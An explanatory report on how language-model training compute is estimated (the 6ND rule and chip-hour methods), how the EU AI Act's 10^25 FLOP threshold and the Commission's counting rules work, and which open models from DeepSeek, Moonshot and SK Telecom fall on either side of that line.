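# Frontier-competitive language models trained with under 10^25 FLOP

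## How training compute is counted and what the 10^25 FLOP line means

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication in the number format computers use for decimals. A training total of 10^25 FLOP has a legal meaning in the European Union.

Models trained with more compute have usually been better, but Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 fit that pattern poorly. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 after training it with about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR cited in Digital Magazin's *Neu*, a German trade-press article. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 that December after training it with about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, roughly one eleventh as much. V3 beat Llama on all six tests shown on the first page of V3's technical report (DeepSeek,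 2024).

| Test | What it contains | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 75.9 | 73.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 90.2 | 73.8 |
| AIME 2024 | A harder American mathematics contest | 39.2 | 23.3 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests, as a percentile | 51.6 | 25.3 |
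| SWE-bench Verified | Faults to repair in real software | 42.0 | 24.5 |

DeepSeek chose which results to put there, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than V3 on three of the six (MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified). V3's developers also had five more months than Llama's to draw on other people's ideas. Even so, Llama used eleven times as much compute, which ought to favour it, but it doesn't do better here. Whether that is surprising depends on what the two compute totals count.

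### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the "405B" in Llama's name means it has 405 billion of them. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens and has it predict each next one. After every batch of text, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score.

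Pre-training accounted for almost all of V3's chip-hours. DeepSeek lists 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for then training the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter for every token.

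### Counting from the model: the 6ND rule

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying incoming numbers by parameters and adding up the products. The forward pass, which processes a token to produce a prediction, uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so it takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

Training then needs a backward pass, to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. That takes two calculations, each as large as the forward pass. One carries the error back from every layer to the layer beneath it, and the other works out how the layer's own parameters should change. At 2 FLOP per parameter each, the backward pass costs 4, and the round trip costs 6. Write N for the number of active parameters and D for the number of training tokens, and the training compute C is

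C ≈ 6ND

Adjusting the parameters adds almost no compute, because it happens only once per batch. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a DeepSeek hardware paper, reports speeds for V3 that imply batches of about 63 million tokens.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Dividing Llama's total of 3.8×10^25 FLOP by 6 × 405 billion parameters gives about 15.6 trillion tokens. The two models were therefore trained on about the same amount of text, and nearly all the difference in compute comes from N, which is 405 billion for Llama and 37 billion for V3.

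N is the number of active parameters. Using V3's total of 671 billion instead gives 6.0×10^25 FLOP, which is eighteen times too high and far over the legal line. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula with the total number of parameters, but only for dense models, where the total and active counts are the same.

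The 6ND rule mainly leaves out attention, in which the model compares each token with all the earlier ones so that it can draw on them. These comparisons use no parameters, so 6ND doesn't count them, and the compute they take per token rises with the length of the text. At a length of 4,096 tokens, Zhao and colleagues put V3's full training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from 6N. For Llama 405B, they give 2,448 billion, compared with 2,430 billion from 6N. Attention makes up a larger share of V3's compute because using few parameters per token reduces the parameter arithmetic but not the comparisons. The table is an imperfect check on the rule, because it puts a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters at 394 billion FLOP per token, below the 432 billion from 6N, so its accounting must differ from the rule in some other way too.

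If all of V3's extra 28 billion FLOP per token is attention, then at 32,000 tokens, eight times the length, attention would take about as much computation per token as all the active parameters together. V3 spent only a small part of its training on texts that long, so 6ND comes out only about 11 per cent low. The error would be much larger for a model that did most of its training on long texts. The Commission's guidelines include a test for when attention is negligible, but their footnote compares a twelfth of the text length with the model's parameter count, and any billion-parameter model passes that test even at a million tokens. This looks like a mistake. A standard layer has about twelve times the square of its width in parameters, and the comparisons between tokens add the equivalent of about the width times the text length, so a twelfth of the length should be compared with the width,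 which is a few thousand in V3.

### Counting from the chips

The other method calculates compute from hardware use, multiplying the chip-hours (converted to seconds) by the chip's peak speed and by the utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieved. The Commission accepts either method. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) rearranged the same formula to calculate training time from FLOP when they estimated the carbon emissions of 5,227 open models.

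DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips to satisfy export rules. When the model appeared, an outsider might have guessed a peak of 1.4×10^15 FLOP per second per chip and a utilisation of 40 per cent. Those guesses give 5.6×10^24 FLOP, 70 per cent more than the 6ND figure.

Most of that gap comes from the guessed speed. The guess of 40 per cent of 1.4×10^15 gives 560 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, while Zhao and colleagues report 385 trillion. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process up to twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones, but the run gained less from this than the guess implies. The published 385 trillion is 39 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak but only about 19 per cent of its 8-bit peak, so a utilisation figure is hard to interpret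 without knowing which peak it refers to.

Two smaller factors explain the rest. The 6ND sum leaves out the long-text phase and post-training, which the 2.788 million hours include, and it also leaves out the attention arithmetic. The three factors are about 1.45, 1.05 and 1.13, and multiplying them gives the full discrepancy of 1.71.

| Method for DeepSeek-V3 | Inputs | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
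| 6ND | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 |
| Cost per token with attention | 250 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.7×10^24 |
| Chip-hours at the reported speed, pre-training only | 2.664 million hours × 385 trillion per second | 3.7×10^24 |
| Chip-hours at a guessed speed, all stages | 2.788 million hours × 1.4×10^15 per second × 40% | 5.6×10^24 |

The agreement between the two middle rows is weaker evidence than it looks. Multiplying 250 billion FLOP per token by the number of tokens each chip handled per second gives 385 trillion FLOP per second, which is presumably how Zhao and colleagues got their figure. The rows do show that DeepSeek's chip-hours and token count are consistent. At the reported 272.8 billion tokens a day, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, and 2,048 chips running for 54 days come to about 2.67 million chip-hours.

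No reasonable choice among these methods brings V3 up to 10^25 FLOP. To reach that total in 2.788 million chip-hours, each chip would have had to average 996 trillion FLOP per second, slightly more than its 16-bit peak. Anyone who thinks V3 reached 10^25 would have to dispute the hours, which DeepSeek reported itself and which, as the company notes, exclude earlier research and trial runs. 6ND remains the practical method for comparing models, because developers of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) often publish N and D but seldom publish their utilisation.

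### What the line is in law

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish directly, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

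The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that the model will cross it. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run begins. Providers in this class have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough threshold for counting a model as general-purpose, and V3 falls between the two figures.

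A provider can contest the presumption, but it bears the burden of proving that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. It could cite, for instance, benchmark results that place the model well behind the leading ones. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the case. Safeguards do not help the provider's case, because the Commission considers a dangerous model with good mitigations to be a model with systemic risk. The standard for "most advanced" also rises as the field progresses, so a model above the line but far behind its rivals has a stronger case each year.

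The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the line. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. A model like V3, which DeepSeek called comparable to the leading closed models of its day, falls outside the Act's presumption but could still be designated.

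The Act lets the Commission change the figure by delegated act to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Act's first substantive amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, appears to have left the figure unchanged, judging by published summaries. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says that deadlines for high-risk systems were postponed but the rules for general-purpose models continue as planned. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* also finds that the rules for general-purpose models were not suspended or deferred. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, has also published answers to common questions, which cover how compute thresholds affect classification. CADE's summary of those answers, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, mentions no new threshold.

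Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025, including the 2024 generation, have until August 2027 to comply.

### What goes into the cumulative total

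The Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute, but 6ND covers only the main training run. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a provider should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on their interpretation of the Act.

Post-training therefore counts, as does generating synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. The provider must include discarded samples, so if a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If a developer merges the weights of several models, or starts from an existing model's weights, the compute that trained those weights counts too. Further training by the same provider after release adds to the same model's total, because the Commission treats everything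 developed from one large pre-training run as one model.

Providers may leave out evaluations and safety testing, exploratory research and failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. In distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of a "parent" model, they may also leave out the parent's training. This could matter a great deal, since a small model may get much of its ability from a large parent whose compute isn't included in the small model's total.

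DeepSeek used its R1 series of models to generate material that taught V3 reasoning skills. Under the Commission's rules, the compute used to generate that material counts towards V3's total if the material is not public, but the compute used to train R1 itself does not. The rules otherwise change V3's total little, since adding the long-text phase and post-training at the reported speed gives about 3.9×10^24 FLOP, under 40 per cent of the line.

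Every operation counts equally regardless of numerical precision, so DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic lowered the cost of the run without reducing the compute counted under the law. The Commission also accepts an error of 30 per cent in either direction. V3 is too far below the threshold for that to matter, but a model with an estimate between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 FLOP could be on either side.

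### A threshold is not a cap

The 10^25 FLOP line in Article 51 is a threshold, not a cap. Crossing it triggers duties, but the article doesn't forbid training a model with 10^26 FLOP or more. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues defend compute as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and call for a mechanism to update the figure. They argue that regulators can use compute because developers can estimate it before training and others can verify it afterwards, but they concede that it is an imprecise measure of risk.

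An imprecise compute line does more harm as a cap than as a notification threshold. Under a threshold, the provider of a harmless model above the line files a notification and argues its case, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. A cap with no such exceptions would prohibit the first model and permit the second. The counting rules would also matter far more under a cap, because a developer at the limit would have a strong incentive to move work into whatever the rules exclude, such as training the parent model used for distillation.

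Some people want to limit AI to tools, meaning systems that do bounded tasks under human direction. A compute cap appeals to them because an inspector can check how much compute a developer plans to use before there is a model to test. The cap is less useful to them if developers can train quite capable models under it, and V3 suggests that they can.

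## Which strong models fall below the line, calculated from published specifications

DeepSeek-V3 is one of many strong models trained with under 10^25 FLOP. Where a developer has published a model's active parameters and training tokens, the 6ND rule estimates its training compute as six times their product. The table below applies this rule to seven models under the line and, for comparison, to Llama 3.1 405B above it.

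*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the specifications of DeepSeek's large V4 Pro and small V4 Flash models, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives those of a successor. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the earliest Kimi model listed here, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A.X K2 is unrelated to Kimi K2. SK Telecom built it from scratch for a South Korean government programme and documents it in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

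| Model | Date | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Training tokens (trillion) | 6ND estimate (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 | 405 | about 15.6 | 3.8×10^25 | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3×10^24 | 33% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0×10^24 | 30% |
| Kimi K2.5 | early 2026 | 1,000 | 32 | about 30.5, including K2's | 5.9×10^24 | 59% |
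| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 | 13 | 32 | 2.5×10^24 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9.7×10^24 | 97% |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 688 | 33 | 8.2 | 1.6×10^24 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 552, plus 196 of lookup memory | 16 | 45 | 4.3×10^24 | 43% |

The Llama row is circular, since its token count comes from the compute estimate. The other rows start from the developers' own figures.

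A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute. Kimi K2 has about 50% more parameters than V3 but took about 10% less compute, and A.X K2 is slightly larger than V3 but took half as much. The 6ND estimate depends on the product of active parameters and training tokens, and it reaches 10^25 FLOP when that product is about 1.67×10^24. A developer with 15 trillion tokens can therefore use up to 111 billion active parameters and stay below the line. With 30 trillion tokens the limit is 56 billion, and with 45 trillion it is 37 billion, which is V3's active count. Training V3 on as many tokens as V4.1-Flash would have taken almost exactly 10^25 FLOP.

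The 2024 and 2025 models in the table were trained on about 15 trillion tokens each, while DeepSeek's 2026 models were trained on between 32 and 45 trillion. In its Flash models, DeepSeek offset the compute needed for the extra tokens by activating fewer parameters. V4-Flash was trained on more than twice as many tokens as V3 with a quarter less compute. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash's base version (the model before post-training) beats the base version of V3.2, a later member of the V3 line, on most benchmarks.

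The 6ND estimate for V3 was about 11 per cent too low, mostly because the method ignores attention. An error of that size would matter only for V4-Pro. The next closest model, Kimi K2.5, would need 71 per cent more compute than estimated to reach the line, which is a wide margin for the 6ND method.

### A total that carries over between releases

Kimi K2.5 is the only model in the table whose estimate adds up two rounds of training. Moonshot started from K2's weights and trained on roughly another 15 trillion tokens of text and images, which took 2.9×10^24 FLOP. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot mixed in a modest share of visual data early, instead of the usual large share late, to improve language and vision together. The European Commission counts the compute used to train any weights a developer starts from, so the estimate also includes K2's 3.0×10^24 FLOP.

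A model family can approach the line through successive training runs even if no single run comes near it. Counting only the latest 15 trillion tokens would give about half of K2.5's actual total. K2.5 could train on another 21.6 trillion tokens at 32 billion active parameters before reaching 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek already compares V4 with a Kimi-K2.6, and the total for any release that Moonshot builds on the same weights must include all the earlier training.

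### Placing a model from one number

When only one of the two numbers is available, it is often enough to show which side of the line a model falls on. Qwen3-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 22 billion active parameters, as its name indicates. It would need 76 trillion training tokens to reach the line, far more than the 45 trillion of V4.1-Flash, the largest count in the table. The biggest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models, activates 23.6 billion parameters per token and would need 71 trillion.

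*Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with an emphasis on Korean, mathematics and code that was pre-trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. With that many tokens, the model would have to activate more than 133 billion parameters per token to cross the 10^25 FLOP line, and no mixture-of-experts model discussed here activates that many.

Dense models of around 70 billion parameters are harder to place by this shortcut. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B would reach the line at 23.8 trillion training tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 23.1 trillion. If Meta trained the 70B model on the same 15.6 trillion tokens as the 405B one, it used about 6.6×10^24 FLOP. A dense 70-billion-parameter model was therefore well under the line with the amounts of text that developers used in 2024. With the amounts DeepSeek uses now, it would be over the line. Llama 70B would take 1.3×10^25 FLOP to train on V4-Flash's 32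 trillion tokens.

Two models trained on the same number of tokens may have processed quite different amounts of text, because tokens vary in length. Motif's developers let their tokenizer learn "superwords", single tokens that span several words, and they calculate that their 12.5 trillion tokens hold as much text as more than 15 trillion from any of the tokenizers they compared. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a smaller vocabulary, so the same text breaks into more tokens, and its developers lengthened one training stage from 32,000 to 40,000 tokens to compensate. These differences don't affect the compute estimates, since 6ND uses the number of tokens the model actually processed. However, a tokenizer that fits more text into each token lets a developer train on more text within the same compute limit.

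### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: 8 billion or 16 billion?

DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash activates 8 billion parameters per token when processing a prompt and 16 billion per token when generating text. Its 40 layers are split evenly between an encoder and a decoder, and the decoder accesses earlier text through the encoder's output. Most prompt tokens can therefore skip the decoder, since no predictions are needed at those positions.

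Training, by contrast, needs a prediction at every position, so every text token goes through both halves and N is 16 billion. That gives 4.3×10^24 FLOP; using 8 billion would halve it. DeepSeek describes the model as having a quarter of V4-Pro's activated parameters. That matches the average of the two counts, 12 billion, but neither count itself, since 16 billion is about a third of V4-Pro's 49 billion and 8 billion is about a sixth. For training compute, the fair comparison is 4.3×10^24 FLOP against V4-Pro's 9.7×10^24, or 45 per cent.

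The 6ND estimate for V4.1-Flash leaves out several parts of the model, but none looks large enough to bring the total to 10^25 FLOP. The 196 billion parameters of lookup memory, which DeepSeek calls Engram, add little arithmetic because the model reads only a few entries at a time. The vision encoder processes nine small patches for each image token that the language model receives, and the 45 trillion training tokens don't include those patches. If the encoder has 0.4 billion parameters, like the one in Moonshot's later Kimi K3, each image token would add as much compute as 3.6 billion more active parameters. Even if every training token were an image token, the total would rise only to 5.3×10^24 FLOP.

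Attention could add more computation, since DeepSeek trained the model on sequences of 64,000 tokens from the start, but the model's design limits the increase. By DeepSeek's reckoning, lengthening the text from 4,000 to one million tokens raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter. That figure counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, whereas the Commission counts them equally. In the least favourable case, with all the added work in 4-bit and everything else in 16-bit, the computation per token would double. Even if DeepSeek had trained V4.1-Flash on million-token texts throughout, which it did not, the total would then be about 8.6×10^24 FLOP, so the model is below the line on any sensible accounting of its pre-training.

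### A.X K2: checking the tokens against the chips

SK Telecom planned A.X K2 around a fixed budget of 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, which allows a second estimate that doesn't depend on parameter or token counts. The budget comes to 3.1 billion chip-seconds. A B200 has a peak of about 2.25×10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the cluster could have done at most 7.0×10^24 FLOP. In 8-bit arithmetic the peak is twice as high and the maximum rises to 1.4×10^25 FLOP, but the chips would have had to average 72 per cent of that peak to reach 10^25. DeepSeek averaged about 19 per cent of the 8-bit peak with V3.

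The direct estimate is 1.6×10^24 FLOP, well below both ceilings. Dividing it by the chip-seconds gives 524 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, or 23 per cent of the 16-bit peak. That is lower than the 39 per cent DeepSeek got from its H800s, but believable for a smaller team on newer chips, and the true figure would be higher if the run finished early. The two methods are therefore consistent, and they indicate that SK Telecom had enough hardware for the training it describes but far too little to have crossed the 10^25 line.

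SK Telecom had 16.2 trillion candidate tokens, but its budget allowed it to train K2 on only about half of them, so it filtered for quality and saved the hardest material for the later stages. Its previous model, A.X K1, also had 33 billion active parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which took 2.0×10^24 FLOP. K2 used less compute and scored higher on all of SK Telecom's own tests. Even training K2 on the entire pool would have taken 3.2×10^24 FLOP, about the same as V3.

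### DeepSeek-V4-Pro, three per cent under

V4-Pro is the hard case. Its 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens give an estimate of 9.7×10^24 FLOP, which is only 3×10^23 below the 10^25 line. That margin is too small to classify the model as below the line without checking what the estimate leaves out.

Rounding alone would not put the estimate over the line. If DeepSeek rounded both numbers down as far as possible, from just under 49.5 billion and 33.5 trillion, the estimate is 9.95×10^24 FLOP, just under 10^25. If it rounded both up as far as possible, the estimate is 9.46×10^24.

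Attention is the largest part of the computation that 6N omits. For V3, the omitted computation came to 28 billion FLOP per token at a text length of 4,096 tokens. V4-Pro reaches the line if its omitted computation is 9 billion FLOP per token, about a third as much. DeepSeek redesigned attention for V4 to compare each token with compressed summaries of the earlier text, which may well have brought the figure down that far at short lengths. But V4-Pro can handle texts of a million tokens by the end of pre-training, so some of the run must have used texts much longer than 4,096 tokens. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's computation per token at a million tokens, but this figure is of limited use here because it describes the finished model in use at one extreme length and again discounts low-precision arithmetic.

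V4-Pro also has a module, unchanged from V3, that learns to predict tokens beyond the next one. If this module is about as large as one layer of a sixty-layer model, and if the 49 billion parameter count excludes it, it adds 1.7 per cent to the training compute, which is more than half of the margin.

One correction would instead lower the estimate. A model turns each input token into numbers by looking up a row in a table. This takes no multiplication, so N should exclude the table's parameters. A.X K2's published dimensions imply a table of 1.17 billion parameters. If V4-Pro has a table of similar size and DeepSeek included it in the 49 billion, 6ND is about 2.4 per cent too high.

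The Commission also counts post-training compute. V4-Pro's margin below the line equals the compute needed to train it on one more trillion tokens, or to have it generate about three trillion. Post-training would not have mattered for V3, but V4's is much larger. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate them all. As a rough comparison, A.X K2's developers used about 0.3 trillion tokens in post-training, after 8.2 trillion before it, and the same proportion would put V4-Pro just over the line.

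| Change to the V4-Pro estimate, each taken alone | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion | 9.70×10^24 |
| Both inputs at the top of their rounding range | 9.95×10^24 |
| Both inputs at the bottom of their rounding range | 9.46×10^24 |
| Lookup table of A.X K2's size taken out of N | 9.47×10^24 |
| Prediction module worth one layer in sixty | 9.86×10^24 |
| Post-training in the same proportion as A.X K2's | 1.01×10^25 |
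| Attention and other omissions equal to V3's per token | 1.06×10^25 |

Most of the omissions make the estimate too low, and their effects add up, so V4-Pro's cumulative total is more likely above 10^25 FLOP than below it. The published specifications aren't enough to confirm this. It is also unclear how much of the post-training counts, because two parts of the Commission's guidelines conflict. The exemption for parent models in distillation would exclude the specialists, but the rule that one large pre-training run makes one model would include them, since they all start from the same base.

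Given the Commission's 30 per cent tolerance, DeepSeek could defend an estimate on either side of the line. A large overshoot is ruled out, because the total would be around 1.1×10^25 FLOP even if every upward change in the table applied at once. V4-Pro is therefore useful evidence of what roughly 10^25 FLOP can achieve, provided the argument doesn't depend on its being slightly under the line. A developer facing a cap could have brought it clearly below by stopping at 28 trillion tokens, which gives 8.2×10^24 FLOP and leaves room for the omissions.

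### Kimi K3, probably over

Both inputs for V4-Pro are public, but the result is too close to the line to tell which side the model falls on. Kimi K3's side is fairly clear despite one missing input.

Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026 under its Kimi brand, introducing it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters, more than three times K2's count. Much of the increase comes from added layers and from more experts used per token. K3 has 93 layers, up from 61 in K2. Each token goes to 16 of 896 experts in a layer, up from 8 of 384, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. In *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* (Rots, 2026), a programmer independently rebuilt the architecture from Moonshot's technical report and counted 104.1 billion active parameters, compared with Moonshot's figure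 of 104.2 billion.

With 104.2 billion active parameters, K3 would reach 10^25 FLOP after training on 16.0 trillion tokens. Kimi's launch post gives no token count, and neither does Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a long summary of the technical report. Token counts for other models give a range of plausible values.

| Assumption about K3's training | Tokens (trillion) | 6ND estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
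| Same tokens as Kimi K2 | 15.5 | 9.7×10^24 |
| Same tokens per active parameter as A.X K2 | 25.9 | 1.6×10^25 |
| Same cumulative tokens as Kimi K2.5 | 30.5 | 1.9×10^25 |
| Same tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | 2.1×10^25 |
| Same tokens as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 | 2.8×10^25 |
| Same tokens per active parameter as Kimi K2 | 50.5 | 3.2×10^25 |

Only the first assumption puts K3 below 10^25 FLOP, and it gives K3 the same estimated compute as V4-Pro, with the same omitted compute still to add. Under that assumption, Moonshot would have trained a model with three times K2's active parameters on no more text than it used for K2, a year later and after using twice as much text for K2.5. K3 would also have had about 150 training tokens per active parameter, fewer than any mixture-of-experts model in the first table. The lowest ratio there is about 250, for A.X K2, whose developers were short of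 compute.

The one piece of evidence for a lower token count is Neurohive's report that Moonshot retuned the ratio of tokens to parameters for K3, but Neurohive doesn't say whether the ratio rose or fell. A ratio far below 150 is possible, since Llama 3.1 405B was trained on only about 39 tokens per parameter. But Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, and training K3 on even the same number of tokens would take 9.8×10^24 FLOP before any additions.

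The additions for K3 are not trivial either. Its attention uses little compute for its size. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis (2026)*, a paper on how models access earlier text, notes that 69 of the 93 layers carry a fixed-size summary forward, while the other 24 attend to the whole text. Those 24 still need more compute as texts grow, and Moonshot lengthened the training texts in stages from 8,000 tokens to a million, although Neurohive describes the longest stages as a small share of the budget. For post-training, Moonshot trained nine expert models, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of effort, then merged their skills into one model. It also started more than 51 million isolated test environments while training and evaluating K3, which can't be read as a FLOP count but probably took a significant amount of compute.

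Moonshot also claims that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which according to Neurohive means that it reaches the same loss on unseen text with about 40% of the FLOP. This doesn't imply that K3 used less compute in total, because a developer can use an efficiency gain to train a better model instead of reducing compute. Moonshot tripled the active parameters, which suggests that it used the gain to improve the model.

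### What lies above the line

Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, is the only model here that published figures place far above the line. K3, the largest open model of mid-2026, would have needed 61 trillion training tokens to match that compute. If its token count was within the table's range, K3 used less pre-training compute than Meta had used two years earlier.

There is no training compute estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, because the inputs that both standard methods need are unpublished. These models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Kimi concedes are ahead of K3. The ratio of training compute between today's best models and the ones below the line is therefore unknown. V4.1-Flash used 1/23 of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run and 1/231 of a 10^27 FLOP run, but we can't tell from open models' specifications which figure is closer to the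 actual ratio.

Llama 3.1 405B used about eleven times as much training compute as DeepSeek V3. That ratio does not carry over to closed models two years later, which may be far larger, far more efficient, or both. This is a reason to be wary of the popular claim that DeepSeek matches the frontier on a tenth of the compute.

Compute ratios among the open models of 2026 are more reliable. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash's base model is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with 45 per cent of the pre-training compute. It also reports that the finished model matches K3 in mathematics and competitive programming. K3 took between two and seven times as much compute to train as V4.1-Flash, if its token count falls within the table's range. DeepSeek acknowledges that V4.1-Flash still trails what it calls "giant models" on agent tasks that need expert scientific knowledge.

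## How close these models come to the best ones in evaluations

Developers often call models trained with under 10^25 FLOP competitive with the frontier (the most capable models publicly known at the time). "Competitive" can mean a small gap in score, a short lag in months, or good results on one kind of task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was trained with almost exactly 10^25 FLOP, comes within a few points of the best closed models in competition mathematics. It is about eight months behind them overall, by one government estimate, and falls far short of them at rewriting whole programs in another language.

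### Scores, lags and kinds of task

The significance of a gap between two models' scores depends on how hard the test is. In US government tests, GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond and V4-Pro scored 90. V4-Pro made two and a half times as many mistakes, although the gap was only six points.

Item response theory corrects for this. It comes from exam design, and it estimates the ability of every candidate and the difficulty of every question together. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the American government, used the simplest version to place V4-Pro. In the model that CAISI (2026) fitted, a system of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

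p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ))

The odds of success, p/(1−p), are then e^(θ−δ), so a given lead in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI rescales ability so that a 200-point lead triples the odds. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 200 points better should solve it three-quarters of the time.

The lag is the time since the frontier first reached the level a model has now. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time a trailing developer will need to reach today's frontier, which has to be forecast. Measuring the backward-looking gap also involves a choice, because a closed model seldom has exactly the same score. The lag is longer when counted from the next weaker closed model than from the next stronger one. An analyst can also fit trend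 lines and measure the distance between them.

When a closed developer releases a much better model, the score gap widens that day, but the lag stays the same. The lag depends on when the frontier first passed the weaker model's level, and the new release doesn't change that date.

The choice of tests affects the estimated lag at least as much as the method does. For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated a lag of about 1.5 months using one popular index and 5.3 months using another. K3 probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, so neither figure measures the lag of models below that line, but the threefold difference suggests that any quoted lag is hard to interpret without knowing which tests were used.

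### What DeepSeek reported for V3

DeepSeek compared V3 with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama 3.1 405B. In the full table in DeepSeek's report, V3 beats Llama on 21 of the 22 rows, GPT-4o on 20 and Claude on 16.

| Test | What it contains | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
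| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems from August to November 2024 | 40.5 | 33.4 | 36.3 | 28.4 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 49.6 | 16.0 | 45.3 | 5.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults to repair in real software | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 24.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 51.1 |
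| FRAMES | Questions that need several documents | 73.3 | 80.5 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions in English | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 17.1 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Short factual questions in Chinese | 64.8 | 59.3 | 51.3 | 50.4 |

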